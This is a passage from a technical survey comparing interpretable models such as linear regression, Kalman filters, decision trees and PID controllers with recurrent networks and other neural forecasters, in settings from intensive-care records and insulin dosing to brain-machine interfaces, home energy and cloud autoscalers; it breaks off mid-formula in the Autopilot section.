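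Real inputs rarely move in perfect proportion, but strong correlation has a similar effect, because slightly different data can then produce quite different weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work in which the same feature's attribution had opposite signs in models of nearly identical accuracy. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) argues more generally that when a large fraction of models is near the optimum, the form of the chosen one reflects random variation in the data. So the abundance of good models, which in the Rashomon argument makes a readable one likely to exist, also makes that model's weights a poor guide to how the process works. Breiman used this effect to argue against statisticians who inferred causes from their fitted equations. Rudin agrees that a model can be interpretable without any causal meaning, and prefers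 to investigate causes by other methods.

The recurrent network learns from the same records and can make the same mistake, so none of this favours it. With the linear model, an engineer who knows that $x_1$ lowers $y$ can see the positive weight and object. The engineer can also forbid positive values for $w_1$ during fitting, but the records would still not distinguish −2 from −0.1. Distinguishing them requires changing $x_1$ alone. One trial with $x_1$ at 2 and $x_2$ still at 10 gives $y = -1$, where the fitted model predicted 2. Together with the old records, this result determines both weights.

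## Comparisons of prediction accuracy on recorded data

On recorded data, recurrent networks sometimes predict far better than interpretable models and sometimes far worse. The choice of features and the care taken with each model often matter more than the type of model. Researchers have compared the two on hospital records, greenhouse temperatures and laboratory machines. In similar work, Meta has compared linear and convolutional forecasters for its servers, and fusion laboratories have compared alarms for sudden losses of plasma.

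### Diagnoses from intensive-care records

Recurrent networks outperformed the other models in an early comparison, the 2016 intensive-care study by Lipton and colleagues. The data covered 10,401 stays in a children's unit in Los Angeles, with 13 variables in hourly steps, and each model assigned diagnoses from a list of 128. The models classified whole stays, so there was no forecast horizon. The score below is the chance that a correct pairing of patient and diagnosis ranks above an incorrect one. Ranking diagnoses only by how common they are scores 0.713.

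| Model | Raw hourly data | Hand-made features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 0.824 | 0.847 |
| Neural network without recurrent state | 0.842 | 0.867 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | not tested |

With hand-made features summarising the history, the network without a recurrent state came within 0.006 of the LSTM. So the linear model still trailed the LSTM mainly because it could not combine features nonlinearly, and its lack of memory contributed little. The comparison on raw data was also uneven. Logistic regression needs a fixed number of inputs, so it received three 12-hour windows from each stay, while the LSTM received the whole stay.

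The size of the gap depends on the measure. Lipton and colleagues also counted how many of each model's ten most likely diagnoses were correct. The average was 1.05 for logistic regression on raw data, 1.17 with hand-made features and 1.22 for the LSTM. The hand-made features closed about 70 per cent of the gap on this measure, compared with just under half on the ranking score. The LSTM gave one more correct diagnosis for every twenty patients than logistic regression with hand-made features. The test set held only about 1,040 stays, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

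### Temperatures in a miniature greenhouse

A greenhouse recording is closer to a control loop because it includes the control actions. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) compares four models of a small greenhouse, a box half a metre wide with a plant, a 100-watt heater and a fan. The data came from fifteen recordings, with one reading per minute and roughly 3,200 readings in total. Two of the models, a linear model and an LSTM, received the last ten temperatures, heater settings and fan states. Each predicted the next minute's temperature, then used its own prediction as an input for the minute after. The other two were a physical equation for the air temperature and a hybrid that added a neural network's correction to that equation.

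In the interpolation tests, the temperatures stayed within the models' training range of 21.8 to 36.9 °C. The LSTM followed the measurements most closely, with the hybrid close behind. The linear model did moderately well and the physical equation did worst. Rasheed and colleagues show the errors only as bar charts, which make the order clearer than the size of the gaps. However, they conclude that the hybrid was slightly more accurate than the LSTM in all conditions, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

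The extrapolation tests used models trained only on temperatures up to 29.7 °C. The errors of the linear model, the LSTM and the hybrid all grew, and the hybrid was more accurate than the LSTM in some cases. The physical equation, which is not fitted to data, was as inaccurate as before. However, two of the three tests exceeded the training range by only 0.6 and 0.3 °C, and the sensor's uncertainty was 0.5 °C. The errors grew most in the test that exceeded the range by 0.3 °C, where the heater stayed off for long periods. An unfamiliar heating pattern, such as a new controller would produce, apparently increased the errors more than unfamiliar temperatures did.

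The two readable models were weak versions of their kind. The physical equation leaves out heat loss through the walls, and as written it implies that the heater at full power would warm the air by about 33 °C per minute. The linear model gives the fan a fixed effect, although a fan cools more when the air outside is much colder than the air inside. An engineer could correct this by adding one feature, the fan's state multiplied by the temperature difference. The hybrid received the outside temperature, which the linear model and the LSTM lacked, so part of its success may come from that additional input.

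### Benchmarks from physical machines

Control engineers have shared test records for such comparisons. Champneys, Beintema and colleagues (2024), in *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks*, ran ten standard models on five physical systems. Each model had to simulate the whole test record from the inputs, with only the starting outputs as a guide. The typical errors (root mean square) of three of the models were:

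| System | Linear, with lag features | Polynomial, with lag features | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic oscillator (mV) | 6.95 | 0.64 | 1.50 |
| Circuit with internal saturation (mV) | 43.4 | 27.3 | 4.45 |
| Positioning drive with friction (mm) | 12.6 | 5.17 | 74.1 |
| Two connected water tanks (V) | 0.685 | 0.413 | 0.490 |
| Two coupled motors, first test (ticks/s) | 0.291 | 0.100 | 0.303 |

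The polynomial model uses powers of each lag feature but no products of different lags. It is therefore additive, with one curve for each of about twenty lags, all of which a person could plot. It beat the LSTM on four of the five systems, and Champneys and colleagues suggest it as a first model because it also needs very little computing.

The LSTM's error was one-sixth of the interpretable model's on the circuit, which limits a signal between two linear stages. That signal combines many past inputs, and separate curves for each lag can't reproduce a limit on the combination. A network with lagged inputs but no recurrent state only reduced the error to 24.8 mV, so the state accounted for most of the improvement. This agrees with the theoretical case for recurrent networks.

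On the positioning drive, the LSTM's error was fourteen times the polynomial model's. More specialised neural models in the same comparison had errors of 2.64 and 4.61 mm, which suggests that the large error was due to the off-the-shelf LSTM rather than to neural networks in general.

### Linear models against Transformers

The best-known dispute about simple forecasters concerns Transformers, which are neural networks without a recurrent state. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that a linear model applies the same lag weights to every stretch of data, whereas a Transformer computes new weights from each stretch. The dispute is therefore only indirectly relevant to recurrent networks, which raise the same question of whether a more complex model is worth using.

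*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared five Transformers with linear models on nine public datasets, mostly at horizons of 96 to 720 steps. The linear models computed each future value as a weighted sum of past values, and their squared errors were usually 20 to 50 per cent lower. For electricity use 96 hours ahead, the linear model's error was 0.140, against 0.193 for the best Transformer. For exchange rates 96 days ahead, it was 0.081 against 0.148, but repeating the last known rate also scored 0.081, so the linear model had learned little of use on that dataset.

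Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models 336 past steps and the Transformers 96, because a longer history did not improve the Transformers' forecasts and sometimes made them worse. On hourly readings from power-grid equipment, a linear model beat the best Transformer only with the longer history. Its error was 0.375 with 336 steps and 0.400 with 96, compared with the Transformer's 0.376. Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the past exchange rates at random. This raised the linear model's error by 27 per cent but barely changed the Transformers' errors, so the Transformers had been making almost no use of the order of the past values.

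These linear models have a simple form but many weights. Forecasting 96 steps from 336 past values takes 32,256 weights, which is more than the number of parameters in the 64-unit LSTM for the heated room. Someone could plot the weights to look for daily or weekly patterns, but there are too many to read one by one.

Researchers went on to build better Transformers and better linear models. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) reports that FITS, which applies a single linear layer to the frequencies in a series, later matched one of the strongest of the improved Transformers with only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that these comparisons all relied on the same few datasets, fixed horizons and average errors. One of Zeng's linear models did less well on GIFT-Eval, a broader benchmark with 97 datasets. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports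 that it had an average rank of 9.2 in a field that includes five statistical methods and seven other neural networks.

### Pretrained forecasters

The dispute now also involves pretrained forecasters, large networks that developers train once on many kinds of series. They forecast a new series from its recent history without further fitting. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a recent one, TimesFM 3.0, had errors 30 to 49 per cent lower than a forecast that repeats the last season, across all eight categories of short-horizon series in GIFT-Eval. A straight line through time did worse than repeating the season in every category, but that method is much cruder than a linear model with lag features.

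The advantage seems to come more from pretraining than from clever design. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) reports that an ordinary Transformer, once pretrained, was statistically tied with two leading models on GIFT-Eval. Pretraining also helps linear components. *Super-Linear* (2025) combines pretrained linear forecasters into a model that competes with larger Transformers, although at 2.5 million parameters it is too large for a person to interpret.

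The method that is most accurate on average over many series may not be the most accurate for one plant. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared three families of pretrained forecasters with four methods that need less computation on 30 datasets, and varied how much data the four were trained on. On 16 datasets the best pretrained model was more accurate at every training size. On six, one of the four was ahead with 5 per cent of the training data or less, and on the other eight, it took at least 20 per cent for one of them to get ahead. With all the data, the pretrained models were more accurate on 18 of the 30 datasets. Their error on pedestrian counts was less than a third of that of the best of the four, but on wind-farm output they were less accurate than ARIMA, a linear model of past values and past errors.

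Five of the six early wins for methods that need little computation came on very smooth series, where the next value is close to the last. The pretrained models always won on the power-grid readings, which were also smooth, so the smoothness of a room's temperature doesn't show which kind of method would predict it better. Jerome and Simon tried to predict the outcome from simple properties such as length, noise and seasonality. They were right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the most common outcome. For most series they therefore recommend a small trial on the operator's own data.

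The study probably understates how accurately ARIMA can predict from long records. It fitted the model to at most the latest 200 readings, so ARIMA could not benefit from a longer record. It also capped the seasonal cycle at 24 steps. With a reading every fifteen minutes, a day has 96 steps, so the model could not represent a daily cycle.

### Tuning and drift

Prediction error can vary more within one type of model than between types. On the saturating circuit, Champneys and colleagues obtained an error of 3.97 mV with a GRU, a slightly simpler relative of the LSTM. *Non-Autoregressive vs Autoregressive Neural Networks for System Identification* (2021) reports 0.39 mV for another GRU on the same benchmark. That tenfold difference is about as large as the one between the linear model and the first GRU.

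An extreme result is a reason to check the set-up. *A Statistical Framework for District Energy Long-term Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) reports a one-year test error of 18.1 kW for a statistical model and 702.2 kW for the best of many LSTMs. The LSTMs received no more than 24 past time steps and a few features, so the almost fortyfold gap reflects that set-up more than the accuracy of recurrent networks in general.

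Studies disagree on whether training pretrained models further on the new series improves their accuracy. Jerome and Simon found that it improved accuracy by a median of only 0.6 per cent and made it more than 5 per cent worse on 11 of 30 datasets. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, found consistent improvements. The studies used different datasets and training procedures, so an operator can't assume either result.

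Drift can change any of these rankings. *Noise Titration* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained forecasters predict chaotic systems mainly by copying patterns from the recent past, and argues that this fails badly when the system's behaviour shifts. For example, if a technician replaces the heater in the room, the recent data describes the old heater. A linear model fitted to last year's data has the same problem, but an engineer can find the heater's weight and change it.

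### When predictions alter the process

A comparison on recorded data cannot show what happens once people or controllers act on the predictions. Suppose a model forecasts that a room will be at 17 °C by nine o'clock, so the caretaker turns up the heat and the room reaches 20 °C. The record shows a three-degree error, although the forecast was useful and may have been right for a room without the extra heat.

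The intensive-care data have a similar problem. An LSTM given only a record of which measurements were missing scored 0.841, better than logistic regression with all the raw data. It was learning largely from the staff's decisions about what to measure. If staff began to order tests on the model's advice, that pattern would change. Lipton and colleagues cite a model of pneumonia risk that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients had done better because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needed less treatment would have endangered them.

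In a simulator, researchers can test models on input values that no record contains. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. It measures skill as the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. The models' skill ranged from 48 to 85 per cent when the future inputs repeated an earlier event, and from −7 to 50 per cent when the inputs went beyond anything in the history. Linear regression on the current inputs fell furthest, from 49 to −7 per cent, partly because many of the simulated relationships were curved. The benchmark fixes the inputs in advance, so a forecast never influences them as it would in a control loop.

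## Experiments in which the prediction drives an action

Two models with almost the same prediction error can lead a controller to very different actions. In a study of insulin dosing, the slightly more accurate of two LSTMs never recommended insulin, because it had wrongly learned that insulin raises blood sugar. Researchers have also used recurrent networks, Kalman filters and decision trees to control cursors, virtual fingers and household batteries. In some of these experiments, the models ranked differently in the control loop than on recorded data.

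### Insulin doses from two LSTMs

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin to lower their blood sugar, and try to keep it between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). If the dose taken with a meal is too small, a second dose can correct it. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, built a program that uses a blood sugar forecast to choose this corrective dose. They tried it with forecasts from two LSTMs.

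Both networks had 64 units and learned from six weeks of one woman's records, in five-minute steps. The inputs were her blood sugar, insulin and carbohydrate intake. The plain network received these as recorded, so a dose appeared as a brief spike at the moment of injection. In the physiological network, a fixed layer first turned each spike into a slowly fading curve:

$$I_t = h_0u_t + h_1u_{t-1} + h_2u_{t-2} + \cdots$$

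Here $u_t$ is the insulin given at step $t$, and $h_k$ is the fraction still active $k$ steps later. For example, if 60 per cent of a 4-unit dose is still active after two hours, the network receives the value 2.4. A similar sum gives the carbohydrates that have not yet reached the blood. Prendin and colleagues set the weights to values typical of the population, with insulin fading over six hours, and did not train them.

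The errors below come from the last ten days of the woman's records, and the other rows from simulations of five periods after meals.

| | Plain LSTM | Physiological LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Error (RMSE) 30 minutes ahead | 21.43 mg/dl | 21.67 mg/dl |
| Error (RMSE) 60 minutes ahead | 33.16 mg/dl | 33.45 mg/dl |
| Corrective insulin, 30-minute forecasts (median) | 0 units | 4.3 units |
| Time in range, 30-minute forecasts (median) | 60.9% | 80.7% |
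| Time in range, 60-minute forecasts (median) | 60.9% | 79.2% |

Time in range was 60.9 per cent both with the plain network's forecasts and without any corrective doses, so the forecasts were of no use for deciding those doses. An operator who compared only prediction error would have chosen that network.

SHAP showed that high insulin values raised the plain network's forecast at both horizons, and that carbohydrates sometimes lowered it at 30 minutes. This is the same wrong-sign error that correlated meals and injections cause in linear models. In the physiological network, carbohydrates mostly raised the forecast and insulin mostly lowered it.

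The dosing rule explains why this mistake led to no insulin at all. Two hours after a meal, if blood sugar is above 180, the program tries a list of doses $i$ and picks the one with the lowest cost

$$J(i) = \bigl(\hat g(i) - 120\bigr)^2 + 10\,i^2 ,$$

where $\hat g(i)$ is the forecast after that dose and 120 is the target. Suppose the forecast is 220 without insulin and changes by $s$ for each unit. Setting the derivative of $J$ to zero gives

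$$i = \frac{-s\,(220-120)}{s^2+10} .$$

If each unit lowers the forecast by 20, the best dose is 2,000 / 410, or about 4.9 units. If each unit raises it by 20, any dose increases both terms of the cost function, so the program recommends none.

The same network could do more harm if the program also ran at low blood sugar. With a forecast of 60 and $s = 20$, the formula would recommend 2.9 units of insulin to someone who needs sugar. Running the program only when blood sugar is above 180 largely prevents this.

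The program can recommend a dangerous dose even when the network gets the sign of insulin's effect right. If the network predicts that a unit lowers blood sugar by 10 when it really lowers it by 20, the program recommends 9.1 units, and blood sugar falls from 220 to about 38. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (Khadem, Nemat and colleagues, 2026) classes anything below 40 as severe. A SHAP plot that shows insulin lowering the forecast doesn't show whether the effect is the right size. An engineer can check the sign more directly by entering several doses into the network with the other inputs fixed and seeing whether the forecast falls, a calculation the dosing program already makes. Checking the size also requires knowing how strongly the patient responds to insulin.

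The study's evidence for better blood sugar control is weak. Prendin and colleagues simulated the effect of the recommended doses rather than giving them to the woman. They fitted a physiological model to the eight hours of data after each meal, then simulated those hours again with the extra insulin. Only five meals qualified, because the woman had to have gone the full eight hours without eating again or taking a corrective dose. With doses based on the physiological network's 30-minute forecasts, the middle half of the results ran from 63.0 to 84.9 per cent of time in range, compared with 42.2 to 72.4 per cent without corrective doses. Any realistic simulator would show a benefit from some extra insulin in these periods, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

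Prendin and colleagues also chose this patient because she kept the most complete meal records of the 12 people in the dataset. Another person logged only 31 of at least 141 meals. With records that incomplete, a network may attribute the combined effect of food and insulin to insulin alone, and the fixed layer cannot fill in the missing meals. Missing meals remain a problem because users of automated insulin systems still have to enter their carbohydrates by hand, according to Khadem and colleagues.

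This experiment shows the value of building knowledge of the body into the inputs. It does not show that an interpretable model doses insulin better than a recurrent network, because the better model was also an LSTM. An engineer could give the same two fading curves to a linear model and require a negative weight on insulin, but Prendin and colleagues did not test such a model.

### Brain signals that move a cursor or a hand

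A brain-machine interface uses brain activity recorded by implanted electrodes to move something, such as a cursor. The user sees the movement and tries to correct it, so their reactions are part of the loop. Researchers have long used Kalman filters for the decoding, with the movement as the state and the brain activity as the measurement.

An LSTM outperformed a Kalman filter in an early comparison by Hosman, Vilela and colleagues (2018), *BCI decoder performance comparison of an LSTM recurrent neural network*. They simulated the loop with recordings from three people with paralysis. Every 20 milliseconds, the simulator picked a sample of brain activity recorded when a target was in a similar direction and at a similar distance from the cursor as the current target. It gave this sample to the decoder, which moved the cursor. On a grid of 100 squares, the LSTM's median score was 2.5 bits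 per second and the Kalman filter's was 1.1. Over two minutes, the number of correct selections minus wrong ones would be about 45 for the LSTM and 20 for the Kalman filter.

These medians cover only 21 of 86 recording sessions, because Hosman and colleagues left out every session in which either decoder failed completely at one of two tasks. The LSTM failed in 42 sessions and the Kalman filter in 55, so the exclusions did not create the LSTM's lead. However, the typical session was much worse than the medians. The LSTM also needed about four hours of training data, collected over 73 days on average, while the Kalman filter did best with about one hour.

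The simulated user could not react to the new decoder. The participants had produced the recorded brain activity while steering with a Kalman filter. If they had used the LSTM live, they might have adapted to its faster cursor or struggled with it. Hosman and colleagues warn that simulated results may not predict performance with a live user.

*Exploring the trade-off between deep-learning and explainable models for brain-machine interfaces* (Cubillos, Revach and colleagues, 2024) tested decoders both on recordings and live. Monkeys moved the index finger, and the other three fingers together, to targets on a screen and held them there. The recordings covered 13 days and two monkeys. In the live tests, one monkey controlled a virtual hand through its brain activity on five days. The four decoders were a Kalman filter, an LSTM, a feedforward network (one without a recurrent state) and KalmanNet,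 a Kalman filter in which recurrent networks compute the gain.

The feedforward network predicted finger velocity better than the Kalman filter on recordings, but in live use it did worse on all four measures: successful trials, speed of completion, directness of the path and information throughput, which combines speed with difficulty. Its worse live results may come from an omitted training step. Willsey, Nason-Tomaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates*, had earlier retrained a feedforward network after a first round of live control. This step, called ReFIT, treats the decoder as the source of most errors in that round. The retrained network's throughput was 36 per cent higher than that of a Kalman filter retrained the same way. Cubillos and colleagues left the step out for every decoder to compare them in their basic form.

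KalmanNet did better than both the Kalman filter and the feedforward network on every live measure. The monkey reached targets faster with the LSTM than with KalmanNet, but with KalmanNet it took a more direct path and completed more trials (97 per cent, compared with 90 per cent with the LSTM). The LSTM ran live on only one day, for 393 trials, while KalmanNet ran on all five days, for 2,801 trials. Cubillos and colleagues adjusted the other measures for differences between days but not the success rate, so the LSTM's lower rate may partly reflect a bad day.

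### What the gain revealed

KalmanNet keeps the filter's two readable equations, one for how the fingers move and one for how brain activity relates to that movement. Only the gain comes from recurrent networks. With a single finger, and with the brain activity already converted into a suggested velocity $z_t$, the update is

$$v_t = (1-K_t)\,a\,v_{t-1} + K_t\,z_t .$$

The factor $a$ lies between 0 and 1, so without new input the finger slows to a stop. A higher gain makes the estimate follow the brain signal more and this tendency to stop less.

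A fixed gain has to be a compromise, because the best gain is high when the finger starts to move and low when it should hold still. If the finger is at rest and the monkey starts to move, so that $z_t$ is 1.0, a gain of 0.6 immediately produces a velocity of 0.6, while a gain of 0.1 produces only 0.1. If the finger should stay still on the target but noise makes $z_t$ equal to 0.2, the high gain produces a twitch of 0.12 and the low gain one of 0.02.

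Cubillos and colleagues found that KalmanNet had learned roughly this strategy. The ordinary filter's gain settled at a fixed value within seconds, while the overall size of KalmanNet's gain rose and fell with the velocity it predicted, with a correlation of 0.79 on recordings and 0.60 in live use. An LSTM has no single quantity with such a clear role, so the strategy would have been harder to see in its internal values.

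They then built the strategy into an ordinary Kalman filter. The modified filter uses a higher noise variance for the finger's dynamics when the finger moves fast, which makes its prediction less certain and so raises the gain. In the heated room, extra noise that raised the prediction variance from 0.04 to 0.12 would double the gain from 0.25 to 0.5.

On recordings, the modified filter's predicted velocity had a correlation of 0.64 with the true velocity, compared with 0.65 for KalmanNet's. Cubillos and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy may not require giving up an explainable model. However, the modified filter set its noise from the finger's true speed, which is part of what it was supposed to predict. That speed isn't known in live use, so the filter ran only on recordings.

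Some of the filter's accuracy may have come from this extra information. The correlation between its gain and velocity was only 0.21, so the filter is less likely to have succeeded purely by copying KalmanNet's strategy. A fair test would run the filter live, using its own estimate of speed from the previous step. Even so, the approach is promising. An engineer can train a recurrent network, look for a pattern in the quantity it controls, and try to write that pattern into a simpler model.

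KalmanNet is only partly interpretable. An engineer can print the gain at any step and see how strongly each channel of brain activity influenced the estimate, but not why the recurrent networks produced that gain. KalmanNet also drops the Kalman filter's running calculation of its own uncertainty, which Shlezinger and colleagues count among the filter's main advantages. A controller could use that calculation to slow a robotic arm when the estimate becomes doubtful.

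### Noise and an unfamiliar posture

Control engineers often prefer a Kalman filter because they expect it to behave predictably when something goes wrong. Tests by Cubillos and colleagues support this for a change in the task but not for large electrical noise. To imitate faults such as a loose connection, they added brief spikes to all channels in the recordings. When the largest spikes, 100 times the normal variation in the signal, lasted three steps, squared velocity error grew about 4,300-fold for KalmanNet and roughly a hundredfold for the ordinary Kalman filter, but only doubled for the LSTM.

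The update equations help to explain the filter's dangerous jumps. A Kalman filter corrects its estimate by the gain times the innovation (the difference between the reading and its predicted value), so a huge reading produces a huge correction unless the gain falls. This update is easy to interpret, but it has no built-in limit. In an LSTM, every entry of the output $h_t$ stays between −1 and 1 however large the input is, which happens to limit the predicted velocity even though the network is opaque. An engineer could add a limit to the filter by capping its input readings. Cubillos and colleagues point to versions of the Kalman filter that resist outliers.

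To change the task, they bent the monkey's wrist by 30 degrees and added a spring that resisted the fingers. They then compared decoders trained under normal conditions with decoders trained under the new ones. When the training conditions didn't match the test conditions, error rose by 8 per cent for the Kalman filter, 34 per cent for the feedforward network, 44 per cent for KalmanNet and 50 per cent for the LSTM. The Kalman filter was still the least accurate decoder, so its stability came partly from having learned less. KalmanNet's readable equations did little to limit its increase in error, which was close to the LSTM's.

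### A recurrent network that tunes a PID controller

Another design puts the readable formula at the end, where it calculates the action. Most industrial loops use a PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It computes the action from the error $e_t$, the difference between the set point and the measurement:

$$u_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I\sum_{j\le t} e_j + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}) .$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the sum of past errors, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Suppose the heated room is one degree too cold, the past errors add up to 4 degrees, and the error has shrunk by 0.2 degrees since the last reading. With $K_P = 1.5$, $K_I = 0.1$ and $K_D = 0.5$, the heater's power is 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.8 kW.

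Engineers normally choose a PID controller's three gains once, but fixed gains can work poorly when conditions change how the process behaves. In *Interpretable PID parameter tuning for control engineering using general dynamic neural networks*, Günther, Reichensdörfer and colleagues (2020) used a recurrent network to supply the gains. They tested it on four standard control problems, each with and without noise and with and without disturbances, for a total of 16 tasks. They report that it did better than a standard PID controller in 15 tasks and better than control based on a model of the process in 13.

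They also acknowledge that a PID controller loses its stability guarantees and its interpretability when a neural network is added. To recover some of both, they analysed whether the gains the network suggests keep the output bounded when the input is bounded. An engineer can then judge those gains in familiar terms.

The PID formula alone does not make a controller interpretable if a recurrent network sets the gains. If the network can choose any gains, it can produce any action whenever the error is not zero. With a one-degree error, it could set $K_P$ to 3 and the other gains to zero to produce 3 kW of heat, or set all three to zero to produce none. An engineer can read in the log which gains produced each action, but can't predict the next action without knowing how the recurrent state will change the gains. The same objection applies to KalmanNet, whose formula allows almost any estimate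 if the network can choose any gain.

An engineer can predict far more from the formula when the gains have limits. If the network must keep $K_P$ between 1 and 2, a one-degree error adds between 1 and 2 kW through the first term, whatever the network has learned. With similar limits on the other gains, the engineer can work out a range for the whole action. Narrower limits make the controller easier to predict but leave the network less room to improve on fixed gains.

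Checking each set of gains separately may not be enough to ensure stability. Suppose a process has two quantities that deviate from their targets, and each step multiplies this pair by one of two matrices, depending on which gains are in use:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every deviation eventually dies out with either matrix alone, but if the network alternates between them, deviations soon grow by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. An analysis therefore has to cover the gains and how quickly and in what order they can change.

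Engineers still combine neural networks with PID controllers. *Hybrid adaptive PID control strategy for UAVs* (2025) describes a network that adjusts the gains of a drone's controller during operation, and *Optimizing the Cascade Deep Neural Network Parameters* (2026) describes one that does this for a generator's voltage regulator. The generator's network has no recurrent state and learned from gains that an industrial controller had set automatically under different loads. It always gives the same gains for the same four inputs, so an engineer could tabulate them and compare them with those the industrial controller set. A recurrent tuner is much harder to check because its gains also depend on earlier readings, so it may give different gains for identical current readings.

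### Decision trees, planners and networks in homes

The home energy experiments in Ruddick's thesis compare several types of controller by the cost of running them. The interpretable one is a small decision tree that sets the action directly. To train it, Ruddick generates many candidate trees, runs each in a simulated home, and uses the best results to guide the next round of candidates. Finally, he removes branches that contribute little. The method selects trees by the cost of their actions, so it does not need an accurate forecast first.

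In one set of simulations, the controllers ran a heat pump in a house for two weeks at a time, under six combinations of season and electricity price. The table shows the average distance from the best controller on each measure, so lower is better.

| Controller | Extra electricity cost (€ per m²) | Extra discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner combined with reinforcement learning | 0.018 | 3.42 |
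| Decision tree | 0.033 | 0.42 |
| Model predictive control | 0.037 | 2.91 |
| Fixed formula (a PID without the third term) | 0.208 | 6.05 |
| Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning | 0.266 | 24.41 |

In this 192-square-metre house, the tree saved about €34 over two weeks compared with the fixed formula. It also matched model predictive control that had perfect forecasts, so a better forecast would have added almost nothing in this house. The tree held the room at about 21.2 °C, just above the lower comfort limit. Model predictive control sometimes let the room cool when nobody was home, but gained little by doing so.

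The results were very different on a simulated power grid, where the controllers managed solar panels, wind turbines and a large battery. Lower scores meant less wasted energy and fewer overloads. Model predictive control depended heavily on forecast accuracy, scoring 14.4 with perfect forecasts and 127.7 when it assumed that conditions would stay as they were. A set of small, readable trees did nearly as well as the perfect-forecast version, scoring 19.2 without any forecast. The better of two reinforcement learning methods averaged 35.6, or 16.2 without four failed runs. Ruddick thinks it fairer to leave these runs out, because the tree method keeps only the best of five training runs.

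In an international competition to manage batteries in a group of homes, where lower scores are better, the tree came seventh with a score of 0.853. A neural network selected by a similar trial-and-error method came second with 0.812. Ruddick attributes part of the difference to the small number of actions a readable tree can express. Each leaf holds one action, so finer control needs more leaves, which make the tree harder to read. Ruddick does not describe any of the networks as recurrent, so these results tell us more about opaque controllers in general than about the value of a recurrent state.

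In the hardware test, Ruddick rotated four controllers daily among four emulated homes, so that no controller benefited from a better battery, and compared their electricity costs over 48 days. Fixed rules, the trees and model predictive control had similar costs. Reinforcement learning had the highest, but it started as a copy of the fixed rules and had only 12 days in each home to learn from real operation, while other work suggests that it needs months.

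In simulation, model predictive control with perfect forecasts would have cost €138 to €140. No controller came near that, and the real version of model predictive control cost €172.80. Ordinary software faults caused some of the gap. One night, after a device failed, measurements reached the forecaster in the wrong order, and it predicted 300 to 400 watts of solar power in the dark. The planner therefore charged the car at too high a power, and that day cost €2.20 more than in the simulation. The planner's inputs were quantities with names and units, which helped Ruddick trace the extra cost to the forecast.

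The tree for the third home was also easy to diagnose. It used the battery to store and supply the home's own solar power until midnight, then charged it until three in the afternoon. This can make sense when there is little sun, as in the training data, which covered January to March. But the experiment ran from April to June, and the home bought electricity that its panels could have supplied later in the day. Anyone could have read the rule before the experiment began, but Ruddick found the problem only after comparing the costs. In a simulation, replacing that rule with the fixed rule for the battery saved €10.50, enough to make the trees cheaper overall than the fixed rules.

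## Deployed autoscalers at Google and Meta

Google and Meta use simple models to decide how much computing capacity their services get, and engineers at both companies wanted people to be able to understand the results. The two systems show that such models can run very large control loops, but the engineers report no measurements of a recurrent network in either system, so there is no evidence here that simple models beat recurrent networks.

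### The cost of too little capacity

An autoscaler is a program that measures the load on a service, calculates how much computing capacity the service needs, and adds or removes capacity to match. These changes affect the load on each machine at the next measurement. Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs on clusters of machines, runs this control loop every 15 seconds by default, according to its documentation page *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*. Horizontal scaling changes the number of copies of a program, while vertical scaling changes how much memory or processor time each copy may use.

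Too little capacity usually does more harm than too much. A program that exceeds its memory limit may be stopped partway through its work, causing delays or errors for its users, while a limit that is too high only wastes money on idle memory. *STARIXNet* (Abdulaal, Aytekin and colleagues, 2026), which describes Walmart's autoscaler, argues that a single underestimate can do far more damage than frequent overestimates.

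A forecaster with a lower average error can therefore be the worse choice. Suppose demand is always 1,000 requests per second. One forecaster always predicts 1,060, and another alternates between 960 and 1,040. The second has the smaller average error, 40 instead of 60, but an autoscaler that followed it exactly would leave the service short of capacity half the time. Google's system weights shortages and excess capacity differently when it calculates the limit. Meta's system forecasts expected demand and then adds a margin.

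### How Autopilot picks a memory limit

*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen et al., 2020) describes the autoscaler that Google built for its internal computing clusters. Engineers had previously set the limits for their own jobs, and they tended to set them too high because running out of memory was worse than wasting it. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot's control accounted for more than 48 per cent of the resources in use across Google's machines.

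Autopilot's designers required its limits to be explainable to the engineers who owned the jobs, so its machine-learning version chooses among many simple models. Each model has its own safety margin and its own decay rate, which determines how quickly it discounts old data.

Every five minutes, a model receives a histogram of the job's memory use. For each possible limit $L$, it counts the readings above the limit (overruns) and the readings below it (underruns). It keeps an exponential moving average of each count, like the one used earlier for the heat stored in the walls. With $o_t(L)$ for the averaged overruns and $u_t(L)$ for the averaged underruns, the model picks the limit with the lowest cost

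$$w_o\,o_t(L) + w_u\,u_t(L) + w_\Delta\,\Delta(L, L_{t-1}) ,$$

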